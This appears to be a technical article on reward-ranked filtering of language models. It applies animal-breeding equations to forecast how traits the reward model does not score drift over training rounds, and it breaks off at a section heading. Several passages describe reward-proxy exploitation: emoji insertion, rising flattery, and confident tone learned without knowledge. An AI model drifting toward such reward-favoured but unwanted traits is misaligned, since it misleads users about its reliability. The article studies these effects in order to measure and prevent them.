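# Side effects of repeated reward-ranked filtering on traits the reward model does not measure

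## The filtering loop and the breeding terms used to analyse it

Reward-ranked filtering trains a language model on a selection of its own output. The developer has the model write several responses to each of many prompts, scores every response with a second model, and trains the first model to write more like the highest-scoring ones. The cycle then repeats with the newly trained model. Practitioners also call the method rejection-sampling fine-tuning or best-of-n fine-tuning.

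The score measures only some traits of a response. Others, such as length, tone and stock phrases, can shift unintentionally. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) reported a crude case in *RAFT*, an early statement of the method. In a first version of their experiment, the scoring model mistakenly gave high scores to responses containing emoji and the "#" sign, and the language model soon began inserting both at random in its answers. They noticed the problem because the variety of the kept responses fell sharply. Most side effects are less visible. A team that plans to filter on one score for several rounds would like to know beforehand which other traits will change, and by how much.

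Animal and plant breeders have studied the same kind of side effect for over a century. When they breed from the individuals that do best on one trait in every generation, other traits change too. They have equations for these changes and long records to check the equations against. Applying either to a language model requires some care in matching the parts of the filtering loop to the parts of a breeding programme.

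### One round, step by step

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model a prompt with a finished answer and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make that answer more probable. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, states that this training needs examples of what a good response looks like. People can write those examples, at some expense, but in reward-ranked filtering the model writes them and the developer uses a score to select which ones to keep.

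The score comes from a reward model, usually a language model altered to produce a number instead of text. Its training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, each pair with a human judgement of which response is better. Dong and colleagues used the standard formula, in which the probability that people prefer response A to response B is

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the human choices as well as they can. The fit is never perfect. Theirs, trained on about 112,000 pairs from a collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, agreed with the human choice on roughly 75% of the pairs they had held back for checking.

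With both in hand, a round of RAFT (short for "Reward rAnked FineTuning") runs as follows.

1. The developer draws a batch of prompts. Dong and colleagues drew 2,048 at a time from a set of about 82,000.
2. The model writes n responses to each prompt; they tried 8, 16 and 32. It picks each next word partly at random, so the responses differ, and a setting called temperature controls how much. All the responses to one prompt, before anyone discards any, form that prompt's pool.
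3. The reward model scores the whole pool and the developer keeps the top response. This is best-of-n selection. With 32 responses per prompt, a round scores 65,536 responses and throws away all but 2,048.
4. The developer fine-tunes the model on the kept responses. In RAFT this meant two passes through them.

The next round samples from the updated model. Dong and colleagues started from LLaMA-7B and stopped each run once its average reward had stayed at about the same level for three rounds. Runs lasted 10 to 12 rounds with 16 or 32 responses per prompt, and 15 to 18 rounds with 8.

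Best-of-n also works without any training. A developer can generate n answers to every user's question and show the best, which takes n times the compute. Fine-tuning on the winners moves that compute into training. The gain from a larger n flattens quickly (Dong and colleagues give an upper bound that grows only with the square root of the logarithm of n), so several rounds with a modest n make more sense than one round with a very large n.

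Developers differ in which model they fine-tune in step 4. RAFT fine-tunes the current model, so changes to the weights accumulate from round to round. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead has the developer fine-tune the starting checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) each round, so one round can influence a later one only through the text of the kept responses. The textbook adds that the literature documents such choices poorly, so anyone reviewing a loop has to ask which model the team fine-tuned.

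### Ranking within a prompt or across the batch

Step 3 as described compares a response only with others to the same prompt. Dong and colleagues also considered global ranking, which samples one response to each of many prompts, ranks them all together and keeps the top fraction. They thought it made better use of samples but mostly avoided it, because the reward model's training does not ensure that scores are comparable across prompts. Each training pair contains two responses to the same prompt, and the formula uses only the difference between their scores. Adding ten points to every answer to one prompt would therefore leave the fit to the human judgements unchanged. A score of 3 on a cookery question and a score of 2 on a legal one need not mean that the cookery answer is better.

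The choice between ranking within each prompt and ranking across the batch matters a good deal for side effects. When each prompt contributes exactly one kept response, the mix of prompts in the training data stays the same, and any difference between the kept responses and the rest comes from how the model answered. Ranking across the batch also selects among prompts. If cookery questions score high, recipes become more common in the training data, and length and vocabulary shift with the subject matter even if neither is related to reward among responses to the same prompt. Breeders face the same choice between taking the best hen from every family and taking the best hens in the flock regardless of family.

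A fixed pass mark has much the same effect as global ranking. In *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), a comparison of training methods, the researchers sampled 192 answers per prompt and kept every distinct answer that an automatic checker marked correct. On a mixed set of easy and hard prompts, this left 7,961 answers, of which 595 (about 7%) came from the hard prompts, so the filter skewed the training data towards easy questions without anyone intending it. Some recipes combine the two kinds of selection. The sample code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) takes the best of 16 responses to each prompt and drops it if it falls below a threshold, so a prompt with no good answer disappears from the training data.

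### Current use

RAFT is three years old and its experiments were small, but the method is commonly used. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) call it standard for training agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps. Developers now tend to combine it with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and reward without a separate filtering and imitation stage.

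*Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes four rounds of reinforcement learning and fine-tuning for ByteDance's image-and-text model. After each stretch of reinforcement learning, the developers ran the newest model on fresh, difficult prompts and added its correct answers to the fine-tuning data for the next version. They also wrote filters by hand to remove endless repetition and "overthinking", which a check for correct answers does not catch. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a similar process for a model for robots and other physical machines. Its developers drew four candidate solutions per question and filtered them for correctness and two other criteria, which left about a million training examples. They then used these examples to train a copy of the model that had not been through the reinforcement learning.

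Both of these loops filter on whether the answer is right, using a checker where RAFT used a reward model. Some developers still use graded scores. *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes using a reward model to choose the best samples for a further stage of fine-tuning, after which the average on one collection of benchmarks rose from 75.32 to 76.33. That average is little help for detecting side effects, since it covers only what the benchmarks measure.

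### The breeding vocabulary, from one flock of hens

*Response to long-term selection for egg production in laying hens* (Poggenpoel, Ferreira and colleagues, 1996) describes a line of White Leghorns under selection from 1962 to 1990. For the first ten generations, the breeders selected almost entirely on the number of eggs a hen had laid by the age of 273 days. They also kept an unselected control line. A change of feed would affect both lines, so the difference between them shows the effect of selection. Relative to the control, egg number rose by 3.07 a year. Three traits the breeders were not trying to change also shifted: body weight fell by 19 g a year, hens came into lay about two days earlier each year, and their first eggs became smaller.

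Breeders usually select for egg number by truncation selection, ranking the birds and breeding only from those above a cut-off. Best-of-n is similar but has a separate cut-off for each pool. Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, points out that the same framework also handles yes-or-no traits such as survival to adulthood. A loop that filters answers by whether they are right or wrong selects on a trait of this kind.

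Suppose a flock averages 120 eggs and the hens above the cut-off average 148. The selection differential, S, is the mean of the kept group minus the mean of the whole flock, here 28 eggs. To compare selection across traits or flocks, breeders divide S by the trait's standard deviation, σ, a measure of its spread. *Selected proportion and selection intensity*, a chapter of a breeding textbook from Groen Kennisnet, defines the result as the selection intensity, i = S/σ. If σ is 20 eggs, i is 1.4. When a trait follows the bell curve, the intensity depends only on the proportion kept. Keeping the best half gives 0.798, according to Groen Kennisnet's lookup table, and keeping the best fifth gives 1.4, the value in the example.

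Real programmes are often stricter. Semida, Emam and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic response and metabolic adaptation to partial-record selection for egg production*, bred from about 15% of the females and 10% of the males in each generation, giving selection intensities of roughly 1.55 and 1.75. Language-model loops fall in the same range. If rewards within a pool follow a bell curve, the best of 16 responses averages 1.77 standard deviations above the pool's mean, about the same as the average for the top tenth of a large flock.

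The chicks of those 148-egg hens will inherit only part of their mothers' 28-egg advantage over the old flock, because some of the hens were selected thanks to a good cage or a healthy winter, which they cannot pass on. Heritability is the share of a trait's variance that comes from additive genetic differences, meaning gene effects that add up and so pass predictably from parent to offspring. Poggenpoel and colleagues estimated it at 0.19 for egg number, and Semida and colleagues got 0.22 in a different breed. At 0.19, and with equally good cocks, the daughters gain about 5 of the 28 eggs. Hill calls heritability "widely misunderstood". It describes variation within one population, so a value of 0.19 does not mean that genes account for a fifth of the eggs a hen lays.

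Body weight is harder, because there are two correlations to keep apart. One is the correlation observed across the flock, where the better layers might, for example, be lighter. The other is the genetic correlation, which concerns only the inherited parts of the two traits. According to Walsh's lecture notes, *Selection on Multiple Traits* (2023), the two often have the same sign and roughly the same size, but they need not, and the change in the next generation depends on the genetic one. In his example, breeders select on one trait, and the chosen parents are 5 units above average in a second trait whose heritability is 0.3. The offspring may go up, go down or stay the same in the second trait, depending on the genetic correlation, so it is wrong to multiply 5 by 0.3 and forecast a rise of 1.5 units.

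A correlated response is the change in an unselected trait that reaches the offspring. The White Leghorns' loss of body weight is one example, and the decrease in the size of their first eggs is another. Poggenpoel and colleagues had an estimate of −0.37 for the genetic correlation between first-egg size and egg number, so a decrease in size was to be expected.

Results from other flocks suggest that such a response depends on the exact score. *Factors affecting direct and correlated responses in a White Leghorn population* (Sharma, Johari and colleagues, 1998) followed another line selected on egg number for 16 generations. That line also became lighter, by about 12 g a generation, while the control line held steady. *Direct and correlated responses to selection in two flocks of White Leghorn* (Brah, Chaudhary and Sandhu, 1999) examined birds selected on both egg number and egg weight. Egg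 number rose by a little over two eggs a generation, much as in the other line, but body weight increased by 9 to 19 g. The inclusion of egg weight in the score is the obvious candidate to explain the difference, since bigger hens tend to lay bigger eggs, but it may not be the whole reason because the flocks were different.

### Matching the terms

In a filtering loop, the counterpart of body weight is an unmeasured trait, which is any property of the responses or the model that the reward model is not built to score. The reward correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the reward score and the unmeasured trait within a prompt's pool. If longer answers to the same prompt tend to score higher, length has a positive ρ, and the kept answers will be longer on average than the pool. Because ρ is calculated within pools, it does not capture shifts caused by a change in the mix of prompts. Transmission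 is how much of the difference between the kept answers and the pool appears in the model after fine-tuning.

ρ is a correlation between observed properties, so it corresponds to what a breeder sees across the flock and not to the genetic correlation. Walsh's trap is therefore open to anyone who measures ρ and reads the side effect straight off it.

Dong and colleagues' figures show that the model does not fully inherit even the reward of the selected responses. In one setting, with eight responses per prompt and a temperature of 0.7, the best response in each pool averaged a reward of 3.41 at the start of the run, while the model's ordinary responses averaged 0.77 on test prompts. The selection differential was therefore about 2.6 points, subject to any difference between the two sets of prompts. After many rounds, the model finished the run with an average of 2.20, still well below that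 of the responses it had learned from in the first round.

The paired terms in the table match least closely in the last two rows, inheritance and recombination. A breeding result that depends on either one needs separate support before anyone applies it to a language model.

| In the filtering loop | In breeding |
|---|---|
| Response | Animal |
| Pool | Population, or flock |
| Round | Generation |
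| Reward score | Selected trait (egg number) |
| Unmeasured trait | Unselected trait (body weight) |
| Reward correlation, ρ | Observed correlation between two traits |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Reproduction |
| Transmission | Inheritance, measured by heritability (loose match) |
| Fine-tuning one model on all the kept responses together | Recombination, the reshuffling of parents' genes in their offspring (loose match) |

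## Forecasting how far an unmeasured trait moves in one round

A team about to run a round of best-of-8 can forecast how much longer or more flattering the model's answers will become by multiplying four numbers. Breeders multiply five to forecast the equivalent change in a flock. Both products follow from an identity that George Price published in 1970, which splits any change in an average into a part due to selection and a remainder.

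### The Price equation

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived Price's identity for a language model in training. Let q be the probability that the current model gives a particular response, and q′ the probability after training. The ratio w = q′/q is the response's weight. It is 2 if training doubles the response's probability and 0 if training eliminates it, and it averages 1 over the current model's responses. Let z be the response's score on some trait now, and z + Δz the score of the same response after training. With E for an average over the current model's responses,

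change in mean trait = E[w(z + Δz)] − E[z]

= (E[wz] − E[z]) + E[wΔz]

= Cov(w, z) + E[wΔz].

The last line holds because the average weight is 1, so the bracket equals the covariance of weight and trait. Suppose a pool has two answers, 100 and 140 words long. If the longer one gets weight 2 and the shorter one 0, the covariance is (0 × 100 + 2 × 140)/2 − 120 = 20 words, which matches the rise in the mean from 120 to 140.

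The second term, E[wΔz], is zero for any trait that a fixed rule computes from the text. An answer with four exclamation marks has four whichever version of the model wrote it, so Δz is zero for every answer, and the average can change only because some answers become more common. If the model being trained also scores the trait, its scoring can change during training, so Δz may not be zero.

A researcher might measure flattery by how far a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text, point in a certain direction. Training changes the weights, so the same answer can produce different activations afterwards, and the direction that represented flattery may have rotated. Soubki and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment by reading activations at layer 12 and training only the layers after it. They concede that this may be impractical in a realistic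 training run.

Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, reports that some critics compare the equation to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to score one more goal than the opponent, which is always true but no help. Frank agrees that the equation is a tautology but thinks it is useful because it separates selection from everything else. The critics have a point about forecasting. Soubki and colleagues calculate their weights by comparing the model after an update with the model before it, so although their result closely matched the measured changes, it could only be calculated after the update.

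A forecast needs weights that are available before training, and the filter determines them. In best-of-n, the winner of each pool has weight n and the others have weight 0, so Cov(w, z) is the mean of the kept responses minus the mean of the pool. The loop's transmission remains unknown. It is a fraction, and is different from E[wΔz], which biologists call the transmission term.

### The breeder's equation and the correlated response

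In animals the second term is far from zero. Frank splits a parent's trait into a part g that it passes on and a part ε that it does not, such as the benefit of a good cage. The offspring receive only g, so Δz = −ε, and the second term cancels whatever selection gained through ε. What is left is the breeder's equation,

R = h²S,

where S is the selection differential, h² is the heritability and R, the response, is the change in the mean from one generation to the next. Since S = iσ, breeders also write R = ih²σ.

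For an unselected trait they need one more step, which Walsh sets out in the lecture notes on multiple traits. Call the selected trait X and the unselected one Y. An animal's breeding value for a trait is the sum of the additive gene effects it carries, and its standard deviation is hσ, where h is the square root of the heritability and σ the standard deviation of the trait itself. Selection on X raises the mean breeding value for X by i · h_X · (h_X σ_X). Each unit of that rise brings r_A · (h_Y σ_Y)/(h_X σ_X) units of breeding value for Y, where r_A is the genetic correlation. The product is the correlated response:

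CR = i · h_X · h_Y · r_A · σ_Y.

Suppose a sheep breeder keeps the fastest-growing eighth of the lambs, for which i is 1.65. Growth has a heritability of 0.36, so h_X is 0.6. The other trait, Y, has a heritability of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 10 units, so h_Y is 0.5 and σ_Y is 10. If the genetic correlation is 0.4, the next generation's average for Y should rise by 1.65 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 10, or about 2.0 units.

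The observed correlation does not enter this calculation and can even have the opposite sign. Walsh (2016), in *Univariate and Multivariate Selection*, gives it as

r_P = h_X h_Y r_A + r_E √((1 − h_X²)(1 − h_Y²)),

where r_E is the correlation between the parts that parents do not pass on. If r_E were −0.4 in the sheep, r_P would be about −0.16. The chosen parents would then average 2.6 units below the flock in Y, and their lambs would still average 2.0 units above it.

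According to Walsh, the breeder's equation requires a sound estimate of heritability, and neither the environment nor the population's genetic make-up may have changed since the estimate was made. Strictly, the equation holds for a single generation from an unselected population, though in practice it usually works for several. Beavis, Lamkey and Mahama add in *Selection Response*, a plant-breeding textbook chapter, that predicted gains tend to be too high, partly because common estimates of heritability also include effects of gene combinations.

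### The forecast for a filtering round

The filtering version starts from a straight line. Within a pool, a response whose reward is one standard deviation above the mean should be ρσ_Y above the mean in trait Y, where ρ is the reward correlation and σ_Y the trait's standard deviation within pools. The kept responses average i standard deviations above the mean in reward, so their trait should average iρσ_Y above the pool. Multiplying by transmission gives the shift in the model:

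shift = i · ρ · σ_Y · transmission.

With ρ = 0.2, σ_Y = 10 points, best-of-8 and full transmission, the shift is 1.42 × 0.2 × 10, or 2.8 points.

In this formula, ρ times transmission replaces the breeder's h_X h_Y r_A. The formula can use the observed correlation, ρ, because the model trains on the kept text itself, including any trait that appeared by chance, whereas a lamb does not inherit the effects of its mother's good pasture. Transmission can, however, differ from trait to trait.

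When rewards follow the bell curve, i depends only on n. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives an exact integral for it, which for the largest of n values is

i = n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx,

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at x and Φ the area to the left of x. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, offer a shortcut that fits on a calculator, (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, for any n from 2 to 100 million. For truncation selection in one large population, i is the height of the curve at the cut-off divided by the proportion kept.

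| n | i, best of n in each pool | i, top 1/n of one very large pool | Forecast shift for best-of-n (ρ = 0.2, σ_Y = 10, full transmission) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.27 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.65 | 2.8 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.97 | 3.5 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2.51 | 4.7 |

Increasing n from 8 responses to 64 increases both the side effect and the gain in reward by about two thirds, so a larger n does not by itself improve the ratio of reward gain to side effect.

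Keeping the top eighth of one very large pool would shift the trait by 3.3 points, compared with 2.8 for best-of-8, although both discard seven of every eight responses. The large pool has a single cut-off, 1.15 standard deviations above the mean. With separate pools of eight, about a third of the pools contain no response above that cut-off (the probability is (7/8)⁸, or 0.34), but the filter still keeps the best response from each. In other pools, it discards a runner-up that would have won elsewhere. Larger pools narrow the gap. Keeping the top 2 of 16 gives an intensity of 1.53, and keeping the top 4 of 32 gives 1.58.

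Plant breeders deliberately accept a similar loss in stratified mass selection, which *Short-Term Selection Response* (Walsh, 2023) traces to Gardner's work in 1961. They divide a field into blocks and keep the best plants from each. Plants in the same block grow in similar soil, so genes account for more of the differences among them. Ranking responses within each prompt likewise removes differences due to the prompt.

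### Several traits at once

Breeders handle many traits together with an equation named after Russell Lande:

R = GP⁻¹S = Gβ.

S now lists the selection differentials of all the traits, and R lists their responses. P is the matrix of observed variances and covariances, and G is the corresponding matrix for breeding values. The selection gradient, β = P⁻¹S, lists the direct selection on each trait. In *Visualizing Genetic Constraints*, Gaydos, Heckman and colleagues (2013) illustrate the difference between S and β with a population in which tall individuals do not breed. The parents are lighter than average as well as shorter, so weight has a non-zero entry in S, but its entry in β is zero because selection did not act on weight directly.

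In a crop example from Walsh, applying R = h²S to each trait separately gives large errors. The selected plants average 10 units less oil, 10 more protein and 100 more yield than the field as a whole. The one-trait equation predicts that the next generation will change by −4.5 in oil, +2.7 in protein and +35.3 in yield, while Lande's equation predicts −13.6, +12.3 and +65.1. The gradient also shows that direct selection was against protein, even though the selected plants contained more of it.

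If a loop filters on one reward score and reward is one of the listed traits, only reward has a nonzero entry in the gradient β, and the forecast for each other trait reduces to iρσ_Y. The matrix form is more useful in reverse, to work out which traits a filter favours. Suppose the kept answers are 0.3 standard deviations longer than their pools and contain 0.6 standard deviations more bullet points, and the two traits have a correlation of 0.5 within pools. Then β is 0 for length and 0.6 for bullet points. The answers became longer only because bulleted answers tend to be long, so a penalty on length would not address the cause. This result is provisional, because a trait missing from the list could explain the increase in bullet points in the same way.

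### Making the forecast

1. Sample pools from the current model, using the loop's own prompts, temperature and n. A few hundred prompts will do for a common trait.
2. Score every response with the reward model, and score the trait with something that will not change during the run, such as a word count or a frozen classifier.
3. Subtract each pool's mean from both scores. The correlation between what remains is ρ, and the standard deviation of the trait scores that remain is σ_Y. Divide the squared deviations in each pool by n − 1; with eight responses, dividing by n makes σ_Y about 6% too small.
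4. Take i from the table and multiply. The product is the forecast at full transmission.
5. Run the filter on the same pools and subtract the pool mean of the trait from the kept mean. Compare the difference with the forecast.
6. After fine-tuning, sample the new model on the same prompts. Its shift divided by the difference from step 5 is the transmission, which can serve as a guess for the next round.

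Step 6 has a close counterpart in plant breeding. Beavis and colleagues describe "realized heritability", which a breeder calculates after selection by dividing the response by the selection differential.

Once step 5 is done, the kept set gives the covariance in the Price equation directly, without assuming normal distributions or linear relationships, so it is a better guide than the forecast where the two disagree. The formula is still useful for values of n that the team has not sampled and for ranking a long list of traits by risk. A disagreement also means that one of the formula's assumptions has failed.

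Sampling error is manageable. With 200 prompts and eight responses to each, the standard error of ρ is about 0.026, which makes the forecast of 2.8 uncertain by roughly 0.4 points. Sampling error is a bigger problem for breeders. Walsh warns that precise estimates of a genetic correlation typically require extremely large experiments.

Screening many traits and trusting the largest correlations can exaggerate the size of ρ. Soubki and colleagues ranked features from a dictionary of 32,768 activation patterns by their correlation with correct answers, then checked the top-ranked ones on new questions. The strongest positive correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.23, and the strongest negative one weakened from −0.40 to −0.37. Skipping the subtraction in step 3 and correlating across all prompts together, as Soubki and colleagues did, can also distort the estimate. A pattern that is active mainly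 on easy questions will then correlate with correctness even if it is unrelated to correctness among answers to the same question.

### Where the forecast fails

The table's values of i are inaccurate when rewards are skewed. If most answers in a pool are mediocre and a few are excellent, the winner stands out more than it would under a normal distribution. For example, an exponential distribution gives i = 1.72 at n = 8. Its mirror image, in which most answers score near the maximum and a few are terrible, gives 0.88. Calculating i directly from the pools, as the average of the winners' rewards in standard deviations above the pool mean, avoids this error.

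When the reward only marks answers right or wrong, and the filter keeps every correct answer, i is √((1 − p)/p), where p is the fraction of answers to a prompt that are correct. This is 3 when one answer in ten is correct and 0.33 when nine in ten are. The product iρσ_Y is then exactly the difference in the trait's mean between the kept answers and all answers, because the reward takes only two values and a straight line always fits two points. Hard prompts therefore produce much larger side effects per kept answer than easy prompts with the same ρ and σ_Y.

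Breeders face a related problem that they cannot see in their data. In *Response to Selection for continuous traits*, Houchmandzadeh (2013) simulated a million animals whose breeding values clustered around two peaks, as might happen when breeds are crossed. The ratio of response to selection differential, which the breeder's equation treats as constant, changed with the cut-off. A pool that mixes refusals with full answers also has two clusters, so a transmission measured at n = 8 may not hold at n = 64.

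The linear formula forecasts poorly for rare yes-or-no traits. Suppose 1% of answers show a habit such as inventing a citation, and those answers score one standard deviation lower than the rest. Then ρ is about −0.1 and σ_Y is 0.0995, and for best-of-8 the formula forecasts a fall of 1.4 percentage points, to a rate below zero. The actual rate in the kept set would be about 0.2%. If the habit raised the score by the same amount, the formula would forecast a rate of 2.4%, but the actual rate would be about 3%. Estimates are also imprecise, because 1,600 responses contain only about 16 examples. Counting how often responses with the trait win their pools works better. Whatever the reward model favours, best-of-n can multiply a trait's frequency in the kept set by at most n. If no response in any pool shows the trait, the covariance is zero and the forecast is uninformative.

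A trait with a curved relation to reward can shift a lot even when its correlation with reward is zero. Suppose the worst answers in each pool are long because they ramble, the best are long because they are thorough, and the middling ones are short. Length and reward may then have no correlation, so the formula forecasts no change. But if length depended only on the square of the distance from the average reward, best-of-8 would lengthen the kept answers by one standard deviation. Plotting the average trait at each rank in the pool, from worst to best, shows the curve.

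An average ρ can also hide differences between prompts. If ρ is 0.4 on coding prompts, which make up half the set, and zero on the rest, the average is 0.2. The forecast of 2.8 points is then right for the kept set as a whole, but nearly all of that change comes from the coding answers, which move by 5.7 points. If ρ is 0.4 on one half of the prompts and −0.4 on the other, the forecast is zero even though both halves move by 5.7 points, in opposite directions.

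Plant breeders face this problem when they select at a regional research station for crops that will grow on subsistence farms. Walsh treats yield in the two places as two separate traits whose genetic correlation may be well below 1. A team whose users ask different questions from those in its training prompts should likewise estimate ρ and σ_Y separately for each type of prompt, and weight the results by how often each type appears in users' questions as well as in the training set.

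## Why a trait moves with the reward and survives fine-tuning

If a trait has a correlation of 0.2 with the reward, the forecast for the next round is the same whatever caused the correlation. The cause matters from the second round on, because some correlations fade without intervention and others last as long as the selection does. Geneticists know fairly well which causes produce which kind of correlation in animals. Most of these causes have a counterpart in a filtering loop, but a language model picks up far more from the kept responses than a chick inherits from a selected hen.

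### Why inherited traits move together

The most durable cause of a correlation between traits is pleiotropy, in which one gene affects two traits. *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* (Rauw, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) describes two mouse experiments that suggest it. Mice from a line selected for quick attacks built more nest than mice from a line selected for slow ones. When researchers selected on nest-building instead, the mice that built more were also more aggressive. Mating cannot separate two effects of a single gene, so the correlation lasts as long as the population carries different versions (alleles) of that gene.

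A breeder can still partly separate two correlated traits, because a genetic correlation combines the effects of many genes. If one gene raises both growth and fatness and another raises growth alone, selecting for growth and against fat favours the second. Selection can also change the correlation. Alleles that improve two desirable traits spread until every animal has them, so the alleles that still vary are mostly those that help one trait and harm the other. Vehviläinen, Kause and colleagues (2012), in *Untangling the positive genetic correlation between rainbow trout growth and survival*, list this as one of two explanations biologists have offered for negative genetic correlations between traits that matter for survival and reproduction.

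Linkage disequilibrium involves two genes, each affecting one trait, whose alleles occur together more often than chance would predict. Suppose a breeder crosses a line of large brown hens with a line of small white ones. In the early generations, selection for size also makes the flock browner, although no gene affects both size and colour. Recombination then breaks up the association. With random mating and no further selection, it shrinks according to

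D_t = D_0 (1 − c)ᵗ,

where D_t is the strength of the association after t generations and c is the chance that recombination separates the two genes in one generation. For genes on different chromosomes c is 0.5, and only 3% of the association remains after five generations. For close neighbours with c = 0.01, about 90% remains after ten. A side effect with this cause therefore tends to weaken within a few generations unless the genes lie close together.

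The other explanation that Vehviläinen and colleagues list is competition for limited resources. *Immune response from a resource allocation perspective* (Rauw, 2012) applies it to immunity, which uses a lot of energy. Fever raises an animal's energy production by 7 to 15% for each degree, and house sparrows used 29% more energy at rest after an injection that activated their immune systems. According to the resource allocation theory of Beilharz and colleagues, natural selection continues until animals use everything their environment supplies as efficiently as they can. If a breeder then selects for production, the extra meat or milk may take resources from other functions. This competition is itself a cause of pleiotropy, because a gene that sends more energy to growth leaves less for other functions. The trade-off lasts while the resource is scarce, so richer feed can reduce it.

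Two traits that seem to compete for the same resources can still improve together. Vehviläinen and colleagues hypothesized that fast growth would reduce survival in rainbow trout, and tested this on records of 249,166 fish. Between the tagging of the young fish and harvest, the genetic correlation between growth and survival was positive, with a mean of 0.17. A parasite that causes cataracts explained the correlation. Fish that were genetically less prone to cataracts both grew faster and survived more often. Earlier in life, though, fast-growing fish were more likely to develop deformities (a genetic correlation of 0.18).

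Correlations can also come from the environment, as when good pasture makes lambs both heavier and healthier, but offspring do not inherit these correlations. Breeders compare relatives to separate genetic from environmental correlations. If the siblings of fast-growing fish survive unusually well when raised elsewhere, the cause is probably genetic. The trout analysis could therefore estimate the genetic correlation between growth in fresh water and growth in the sea, even though no fish grew to harvest in both.

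### The same causes in a filtering loop

In the simplest case, the reward model mistakenly rewards the trait itself, as it did with emoji in the first RAFT run. A developer can check for this by adding or removing the trait in a sample of responses, changing nothing else, and scoring them again. If the scores change, every round will push the trait in the same direction until someone corrects the reward model or the responses stop varying in that trait.

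A trait and the reward may instead share a cause, as growth and survival do in the trout. When a model works through a problem in steps, its answer is longer and more likely to be right. When it has learned a fact, it tends to answer correctly and without hedging. The editing test should show little change in these cases, because deleting a hedge from a wrong answer does not make it right. The correlation lasts only as long as the cause varies within pools. Once every response to a prompt works through the steps, length no longer correlates with reward.

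A third possibility is that the trait and the content the reward model favours both take up limited space in the response. If responses may contain at most 300 words and the reward model favours worked examples, the examples leave less room for caveats. Raising the limit and measuring ρ again would show whether the limit was responsible.

Linkage disequilibrium has a looser counterpart in language models. Two habits may occur together only because they did so in the text the model first learned from, as British spelling might go with a formal tone. If the reward model favours formality, British spelling becomes more common too. In a flock, recombination would halve an association between unlinked genes every generation, but sampling and fine-tuning don't automatically weaken associations. For this one to weaken, the model has to write formal answers with American spelling often enough for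 the filter to keep some, and the filter doesn't favour those answers over formal ones with British spelling. Accidental associations may therefore last longer in a language model than in hens. A team can check by tracking the correlation between the two habits from round to round.

### A limited budget and an incomplete score

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned the idea of competition for resources into a theorem about incomplete goals. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A constraint limits how much of everything the world can hold at once, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. The person gives a machine a proxy goal that covers only J of the L attributes, and the machine increases the proxy step by step until it is as high as the constraint allows.

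The first result is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest value, because the machine could convert any remaining amount into something the proxy counts. The second result needs a further condition, which is roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of utility, the feasible states with at least that utility form a compact set. Under that condition, optimising any fixed proxy eventually brings the person's utility below any chosen level, provided that some attribute outside the proxy can fall far enough. The compactness condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

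Their example is a recommendation system whose four attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy covers only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a utility of 16. As the system shifts resources towards the proxy, utility first rises, reaching 20 when all four attributes are at 5. If the lowest possible value is zero, utility then falls to about 14, with revenue and engagement at 7.1 and the other two at zero.

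This theorem is close to the resource allocation theory of animal production, and both imply an unavoidable trade-off only when there is no slack. Beilharz and colleagues assume that natural selection has already used up all the easy improvements, while Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the optimiser runs to the end. A language model in its third round of filtering satisfies neither assumption. It may well become more accurate and clearer at the same time, as the trout grew faster and survived better. Traits also don't all compete for the same resource. In a response of fixed length, more examples leave less room for caveats, but accuracy need not come at the expense of politeness. The theorem is a good reason to expect harm eventually when a fixed, incomplete score meets a hard limit, but it can't predict whether harm will occur in any particular round.

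### What fine-tuning passes on

The forecast for a filtering round can start from the observed correlation between the trait and the reward, because fine-tuning raises the probability of every word in a kept response, whether the word reflects a stable tendency of the model or chance. Suppose one of eight answers to a tax question happens to open with a joke and also happens to state the right rate. The filter keeps it, and the joke goes into the training data along with the rate. Breeding differs because parents pass on their genes but not the traits they acquire during life.

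Fine-tuning minimises a loss that is lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of the kept responses. A model that reached this minimum would exactly match the kept set's average length, its share of jokes and every other property that a fixed rule can compute from text. In breeding terms, heritability would be 1 and the distinction between genetic and environmental correlation would disappear.

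A joke in one kept response does not establish a trend. Across 2,000 prompts, incidental traits unrelated to reward appear about as often in the kept set as in the pools, and only traits that tend to occur with higher reward change the average.

Real fine-tuning falls short of the ideal, which is worrying for traits like confidence. If the model is right more often when it sounds sure, the kept answers will sound surer than the pool. The model can then learn the confident tone without the knowledge behind it, because the text shows the tone but may not contain the knowledge, especially for questions outside the training set. A trout has no equivalent way to inherit the fast growth of a cataract-resistant fish without its resistance.

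### Changes outside the kept text

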